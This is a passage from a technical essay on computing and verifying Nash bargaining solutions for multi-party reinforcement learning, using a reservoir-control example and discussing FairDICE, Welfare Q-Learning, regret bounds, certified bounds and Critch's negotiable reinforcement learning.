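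A party's total depends on the policy in a complicated way, because opening the gates in May changes which states occur in June. The way round this is to describe a policy by how often each state and action occurs. Let *q*ₕ(*s*, *a*) be the probability that at step *h* the reservoir is in state *s* and the controller takes action *a*. Party *i*'s expected utility is then the sum of *q*ₕ(*s*, *a*) × *r*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) over all steps, states and actions, where *r*ᵢ is its reward. This is linear in *q*. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, set out the resulting programme for processes that run forever. With a fixed number of steps and a baseline *b*ᵢ for each party, it becomes:

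maximise Σᵢ log(Σ *q*ₕ(*s*, *a*) *r*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *b*ᵢ)

subject to three constraints:

- No *q*ₕ(*s*, *a*) is negative.
- At the first step, the probabilities of all the actions in a state add up to the probability of starting in that state.
- At every later step, the probability of being in a state equals the total probability of arriving there from the step before.

To recover the policy, the solver divides *q*ₕ(*s*, *a*) by its sum over all actions in state *s*. The result is the probability that the controller takes action *a* in state *s* at step *h*. The programme can also limit the probability of an overflow with one more linear constraint, because that probability is the sum of *q* over the states in which water first goes over the dam.

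With 100 water levels, five types of weather, 20 gate settings and 12 monthly decisions, the programme has 120,000 variables and 6,000 flow constraints, which ordinary solvers can handle. Ten linked reservoirs with 100 levels each would have 10²⁰ combinations of water levels, too many for any computer to list.

### Checking that no better bargain exists

The bound from the proof of Nash's theorem can also be used to test any proposed bargain. A policy's score is the sum of the parties' gains, each divided by that party's gain under the proposal. If no policy scores more than *n*, the number of parties, the proposal is the Nash solution. If the highest score is *T*, no policy or lottery has a Nash product more than (*T*/*n*)*ⁿ* times the proposal's, because the product of *n* positive numbers is at most their average raised to the power *n*.

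The test can also guide the search. Suppose training has found only A and C. The Nash solution is then a coin toss worth 6 to the farmers and 3 to the town, with a product of 18. The weights are 1/6 and 1/3, so A and C each score 2. The solver looks for the policy with the highest weighted sum under these weights, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a single reward. Training finds B, which scores 6/6 + 5/3, or about 2.67. The test then shows that no bargain has a product above 32. The solver adds B to the list and solves again. Under the new weights nothing scores above 2, so the search ends at B, whose product is 30.

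This loop is a natural candidate for the method Dalrymple sought in his 2024 funding call, since each iteration is one ordinary training run. It would also fit his earlier design, where it would choose the weightings to use in training, replacing a fixed grid.

An untrusted AI can supply the proof for the last step. It must give a number for every state and step that is at least the weighted reward from any action plus the expected number for the next state. The number for the starting state is then an upper bound on what any policy can achieve, and the verifier only has to check the inequalities one at a time. To stop unsafe policies from loosening the bound, the AI can subtract a penalty from the reward for each overflow, then add the penalty times the permitted probability of an overflow to the bound.

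This proof has the same limits as the flow programme because it needs a number for every state. For larger models, the AI would have to give a formula for these numbers, and the verifier would have to check the inequalities over whole regions of states.

### Choices without lotteries

Allowing lotteries can make a Nash policy much easier to compute. Suppose the water authority has 200 licences to hand out, each to either the farmers or the town, and the two parties agree on what each licence is worth. The total value is fixed, so the Nash product is largest when the two shares are as nearly equal as possible. Finding that split is the partition problem, which no known method solves quickly in every large case. If the parties accept a lottery, tossing one coin for all 200 licences gives each party half the total value in expectation, and no split has a higher Nash product.

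Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved a stronger result for decision processes. They started from a known result about dividing goods among people who value a set of goods at the sum of its items' values. Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a division whose Nash product is within a certain constant factor of the highest possible. They turned any such problem into a decision process with one step for each item, in which each action assigns the item to a person. The process isn't random, so a good policy would give a good division of the goods. They left open how close an efficient algorithm can come in general.

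Banning lotteries adds little difficulty if the solver has a short list of policies, since it can multiply the parties' gains under each one. The problem becomes hard when a policy consists of many separate yes-or-no choices that the parties refuse to settle by chance.

### The order of averaging and multiplying

Fan and colleagues maximised a slightly different quantity from Nash's. They took the geometric mean of the parties' totals in each run of the process and then averaged over runs, whereas Nash averaged first and then multiplied. For a coin toss between policies A and C, Nash's order gives 6 × 3 = 18, while the other order gives zero, because in each run one of the two parties gains nothing.

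They chose this method because a policy can look fair on average but be unfair in every run. In their example, one policy tosses a coin and gives everything to one of two people, and a second gives each of them slightly less than half for certain. Scoring each run separately and averaging the scores selects the second policy. But both people would prefer the toss by their own utility functions, so the method can pick an outcome that is worse for everybody in the sense that Nash's axioms use. People can reasonably object to the toss, but their objection is to using expected utility to judge what each party receives.

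Averaging the plain product over runs has a different fault, which is that it favours policies whose gains rise and fall together. For two parties, the expected product equals the product of the expected gains plus their covariance, which measures how far the gains move together. Suppose a policy gives the farmers 12 and the town 10 half the time, and gives both nothing otherwise. Each party values it as much as B, but its expected product is 60 and B's is 30. A solver that maximised the expected product would choose this gamble over B even if it lowered both parties' expected gains a little.

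The order also affects how much the controller must remember. In another of Fan and colleagues' examples, one of *n* people receives a unit at random, and the controller then chooses one person to leave out and gives everyone else a unit. A controller that remembers the first step leaves out the lucky person, so everyone ends up with 1. Without memory, no controller can score more than 1/*n* on their measure. On Nash's measure, leaving out a random person does as well as possible, because each person expects 1/*n* from the first step and 1 − 1/*n* from the second. Nash's measure is therefore easier to compute and needs simpler policies, but only because it does not account for who was lucky in a particular run.

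### Learning a Nash policy

When nobody can list all the states, engineers have to train a policy. Most reinforcement learning methods estimate the total future reward from each state. After each step, they update that estimate using the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state. This works for totals but not for the logarithm of a total, because that isn't the sum of the logarithms of the individual rewards.

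For example, suppose one policy sends all the water to the farmers in July and to the town in August, so their rewards are (1, 0) and then (0, 1). Another splits the water each month, for rewards of (0.4, 0.4) twice, since small deliveries lose more to evaporation. A learner that received the product of the two parties' rewards each month would score the first policy at 0 and the second at 0.32. But over both months, the first policy gives each party 1 and the second gives each only 0.8.

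Fan and colleagues' method, Welfare Q-Learning, keeps a separate estimate of future reward for each party and a running total of what each has received, then takes the action with the best combined result. In both a simulated taxi service and a game of collecting three kinds of resource, it reached higher average Nash welfare than using fixed weights or switching between policies trained for one party each. They tested scale invariance by raising the reward for one resource to 50. The learner with fixed weights started gathering that resource and ignored another, while the Nash learner gathered much the same mixture as before. Welfare Q-Learning trained more slowly as the number of parties grew.

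Kim and colleagues' method, FairDICE, is closer to the flow programme. It learns from recorded behaviour without further trials, and penalises policies that stray from what the records cover. It also learns a weight for each party, which settles at 1 divided by that party's return. Several policies can tie under these weights if there is no penalty, as A and B did. The penalty makes the best policy unique, and optimising with the fixed weights recovers that policy.

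FairDICE was tested in a small grid of four rooms with three goals, each of which rewarded a different party. The data came from 300 runs of a policy that moved at random.

| Policy | Total reward | Sum of logarithms | Evenness (1 is equal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement, the source of the data | 0.024 | −16.10 | 0.710 |
| FairDICE, maximising the total | 0.086 | −17.33 | 0.500 |
| FairDICE, maximising the Nash product | 0.082 | −10.77 | 0.996 |

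The Nash policy gave up about 5 per cent of the total and reached all three goals almost equally often.

Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce these results in *[Re] FairDICE*. With the original code and a commercial convex solver, they reproduced the small experiments exactly. The code for the larger ones, on simulated walking and running robots, contained an error. It multiplied every recorded action by every weight instead of by its own weight, so all the actions counted equally. In these experiments, FairDICE had only been imitating the data. The original team confirmed the mistake, which nobody had noticed because the robots still moved sensibly.

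After Adema and colleagues corrected the code, the results depended heavily on the strength of the penalty. Most settings did worse than plain imitation, and there was no clear pattern to guide the choice of setting. With tuning, the method did about as well as imitation on most datasets and clearly better on one. In a new test with 100 parties, it learned a policy close to a fair one from random behaviour. It failed when the training data came from a biased policy.

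The error is a good reason to use the optimality test described above. A policy that merely imitated the data would normally fail that test, even if it looked plausible. The robot experiments had no world model to run such a test against, but davidad's design would have one.

Other research has looked for alternatives that are easier to learn. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the generalised Gini function, a weighted sum of the parties' values that gives the largest weight to whoever has least, the next largest to whoever has second least, and so on. The paper proves that, for piecewise-linear functions of this kind, the fair policies are among those that are best for some fixed weighting, so one network can learn a range of fair policies. Policies that act partly at random, or that take past rewards into account, were fairer still.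 But the Gini function compares the parties' values directly, so it needs the common scale that Nash avoids.

*Regret* is a learner's total shortfall from the best policy over its rounds of practice. Mandal and Gan proved that regret in the Nash product can grow exponentially with the number of parties, while regret in the worst-off party's value need not grow with it at all. Much of the difference comes from the units. If each of *n* parties can receive up to 1 at each of *H* steps, the product can be as large as *Hⁿ*, so a small proportional shortfall can be a large absolute one.

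Using the geometric mean removes this effect but slows learning. *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) shows that when options with unknown rewards are chosen repeatedly, the best achievable regret for *N* parties over *T* rounds grows as *T* to the power (*N* − 1)/*N*. With ten parties and a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, the average regret would be about 0.25 per round, compared with 0.001 if regret grew as the square root of *T*. Learning is slow because the geometric mean is very steep near zero. If nine parties have 1, raising the tenth from 0 to 0.001 raises the mean from 0 to about 0.5.

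These results matter most for systems that learn by acting on real people. In davidad's design, learning happens inside the world model, where mistakes waste only computing time.

### Certified bounds

For a large model, a verifier can usually prove only that a policy's value to a party lies within some range. davidad proposed finding the worst case with a certified *branch-and-bound* algorithm. The algorithm divides the possible scenarios into groups and calculates a bound for each. It discards the groups that cannot contain the worst case and repeats the process on the rest. AI heuristics can speed this up by suggesting which group to divide next, and a bad suggestion wastes time but doesn't make the bound wrong.

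If the verifier can establish every gain to within half a point, the farmers' gain from B is between 5.5 and 6.5, the town's is between 4.5 and 5.5, and the Nash product is between 24.75 and 35.75. For small errors, the proportional error in the product is roughly the sum of the proportional errors in the gains, here 8 per cent from the farmers and 10 per cent from the town, so the party with the smallest gain contributes most. If a rowing club gains 0.1 from the policy, its certified range is from −0.4 to 0.6, and the verifier cannot confirm that the policy passes the club's veto. The designers should therefore concentrate computing time on the parties who gain least. Otherwise, a party with almost nothing at stake could block a policy because the proof was imprecise.

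If the errors are proportional, the solver can still put a bound on how far its choice falls short of the best policy. Suppose its estimate of every gain is within 10 per cent of the truth, and no policy leaves any party below the baseline. For *n* parties, the policy with the highest estimated product of gains then has a true product at least (0.9/1.1)*ⁿ* times the best possible, which is 67 per cent for two parties but only 13 per cent for ten. The geometric mean of the gains is a better guide to what the parties lose, and it is at least 82 per cent of the best possible for any number of parties.

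However, a guarantee about the product does not protect each party's share. If the solver underestimated the farmers' gain from B at 5.5 instead of 6, it would choose a lottery that picks B with probability 12/13 and A otherwise. The true product would fall by less than 1 per cent, but the town would lose almost 8 per cent of its gain.

Errors in the baseline have similar effects and are harder to find. If the solver puts the town's baseline at −1 instead of 0, the lottery that picks B with probability *p* and A otherwise has the product (12 − 6*p*)(5*p* + 1), which is highest at *p* = 0.9. The result therefore moves from (6, 5) to (6.6, 4.5). Setting the baseline too high changes nothing here until the error exceeds 4 points, because B is a corner of the frontier. The town should therefore worry much more about underestimating its baseline than overestimating it, at least for choosing among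 these policies.

After deployment, people can compare the policy's forecasts with what happens, but they cannot check the baseline this way because the world without the AI no longer exists. For the reservoir, decades of records of manual operation would help. No such records exist for a world without superintelligence over the next thirty years, so that baseline would depend entirely on the world model.

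The solver can avoid some of the error by estimating each gain directly as a difference. Suppose the farmers score the baseline, manual operation, at 40 in a dry decade and 55 in a wet one, and a policy at 46 and 61. Their gain is 6 in both cases. If the verifier bounded the two values separately, it would have to allow for a policy value of 46 and a baseline of 55, a gain of −9. It should instead compare the policy and the baseline under the same weather.

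### Several world models

davidad's world model contains a set of probability distributions, so a party's gain may differ from one distribution to the next. A cautious solver can give each party its lowest gain over the whole set. For a lottery over a list of certified policies, the gain under any single model is linear in the probabilities. The lowest of several linear functions is concave, and so is its logarithm. The problem therefore stays convex, although the solver needs a reliable way of finding the worst model for each party.

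The flow programme does not extend as easily, because the frequencies *q* depend on the model. Under one model, a lottery between two policies has the same frequencies as a single policy that makes random choices along the way, so the solver can replace one with the other. Under a different model, the lottery and the single policy may give different results, so a verifier that had passed both policies in the lottery would still have to check the single policy from scratch.

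The worst model for the farmers may also differ from the worst model for the town. Suppose one policy gives the farmers and the town gains of (8, 3) in a wet world and (4, 7) in a dry one, and an alternative gives them (4.5, 4) in both. If the solver takes each party's worst case separately, it scores the first policy at 4 × 3 = 12 and the alternative at 4.5 × 4 = 18, so it picks the alternative. If it instead uses the lowest product in any single model, it scores the first policy at 24 and picks that. Both methods lead to convex problems. Taking the worst cases separately guarantees the town 4 instead of 3 here, but it compares combinations of gains that may not occur in any model.

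Mandal and Gan also plan over a set of models, but their learner assumes the most favourable model that its data allow, because optimism leads it to explore. They proved that this calculation takes polynomial time for the Nash product. For safety, a solver must instead assume the least favourable model.

### Parties with different models

The parties can share a set of models only if they agree on what belongs in it. davidad wanted to accept separate models from separate stakeholders, and Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what an efficient policy looks like in that case.

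In Critch's setting, two players choose a policy for a machine that will act over several steps. Each player has their own utility function and probabilities for how the world works and what the machine will observe. Critch proved that every policy that is Pareto-optimal by the players' own probabilities gives each player a starting weight and updates it as observations arrive. At each step, the machine multiplies each player's starting weight by the probability that player gave to the observations so far. It then chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of expected utilities, each calculated using that player's beliefs.

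To prove this, Critch imagines a single decision problem that starts with the toss of a weighted coin. If it lands heads, the first player's model is true and the machine should serve the first player's utility function. If it lands tails, the same holds for the second player. A policy's expected utility in this problem is the weighted sum of its expected utilities for the two players, so the Pareto-optimal policies are those that are optimal in the problem for some weighting of the coin. A machine that cannot see the toss would use Bayes' rule to infer from its observations how the coin landed, and so would come to favour the player whose model predicted those observations better.

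For the reservoir, suppose the policy may depend on whether the first season is wet or dry. The farmers are 90 per cent sure of a wet season and the town is 90 per cent sure of a dry one. The Nash solution is to follow A if the season is wet and C if it is dry. By their own forecasts, the farmers expect 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 and the town expects 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so both prefer this policy to B, which gives the farmers 6 and the town 5. The starting weights are 1/10.8 for the farmers and 1/5.4 for the town, an exchange rate of 2 farmers' points for each town point. After a wet season the rate falls to 2 × 0.1/0.9, or about 0.22, and after a dry one it rises to 2 × 0.9/0.1 = 18. A has the highest weighted sum at any rate below 1.2 and C at any rate above 6, so these rates select A after a wet season and C after a dry one, as the policy requires.

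Critch gives a similar example about dividing a cake, in which both players expect 27 from a conditional policy and 20 from an even split. He proves that no machine with fixed weights can match the conditional policy. If the players have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the result reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

The policy is in effect a bet on the weather, and gains from a bet between people who disagree are suspect. No single forecast could give both 10.8 to the farmers and 5.4 to the town. If the probability of a wet season is one half, they get 6 and 3 on average, and B would have been at least as good for both. At any probability strictly between 0 and 1, some lottery that includes B would be better for both. When parties use different models, the solver can therefore return a Nash product that is large mostly because of errors in those models.

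Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from each other, so that any remaining disagreement is considered and sincere. This is a demanding condition for rival governments. The loss of weight from poor predictions could also become severe over time. If one party gave odds of 9 to 1 against what happened in three seasons running, and another gave 9 to 1 in favour, the first party's relative weight would fall by a factor of 729. Under the theorem, it could regain that weight only by predicting better later. The veto would not help, because it applies to what the party expected at the start. A coalition that wanted to protect members with poor forecasts would have to set a floor in the specification. The verifier would also have to check safety in every party's model, since one party's confidence should not excuse a risk to another.

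Critch regarded the theorem as only a first step. It does not specify which weights to use or guarantee that both players do better than they would without a deal. When the frontier has straight edges, the weights may pick out a whole edge instead of a point. The Nash solution solves all three problems. Each party's expected gain under its own model is still linear in the probabilities of a lottery over a fixed list of policies, so the solver's problem stays convex. Searching every policy is harder, because the best one must depend on how well each party has predicted events. Critch also warned that players might misreport their beliefs or exaggerate their alternatives.

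### The cost of the other rules

When lotteries are allowed and the model is small and known, the four rules take about the same amount of computation, so a designer has little computational reason to choose another rule over the Nash solution.

| Rule | With lotteries and a small known model | The 200 licences, without lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | One linear programme | Easy, since every division has the same total |
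| Egalitarian | One linear programme that raises the smallest gain | As hard as the partition problem |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | One linear programme for each party's best gain, then one more | As hard as the partition problem |
| Nash | One convex programme with logarithms | As hard as the partition problem |

Linear programmes have a small advantage because software can solve them exactly, using fractions. With three or more parties, the Nash probabilities may be irrational, so a solver can only approximate them. The optimality test still gives a verifiable limit on how far the approximation falls short of the optimum. The corrected egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, which avoid wasting gains, may need an extra linear programme for each party.

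In the column without lotteries, the utilitarian sum stays easy to maximise even if the parties value the licences differently, because each licence can go to whoever values it most. The egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules are hard for the same reason as the Nash solution, since all three select the most equal split when both parties value every licence alike. The generalised Gini function is harder than the Nash product in Mandal and Gan's analysis. Their method for optimistic planning takes polynomial time for the Nash product and for the worst-off party's value, but its running time for the generalised Gini function grows exponentially with the number of parties.

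The utilitarian sum has a clear advantage at larger scales, because it needs only one ordinary training run once the parties have agreed on an exchange rate. The search described earlier needs several runs to find the Nash solution. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution needs a run for each party to find the ideal point, and the verifier has to prove that no certified policy would give that party more than its run did. A thousand parties would require a thousand proofs before the bargaining starts.
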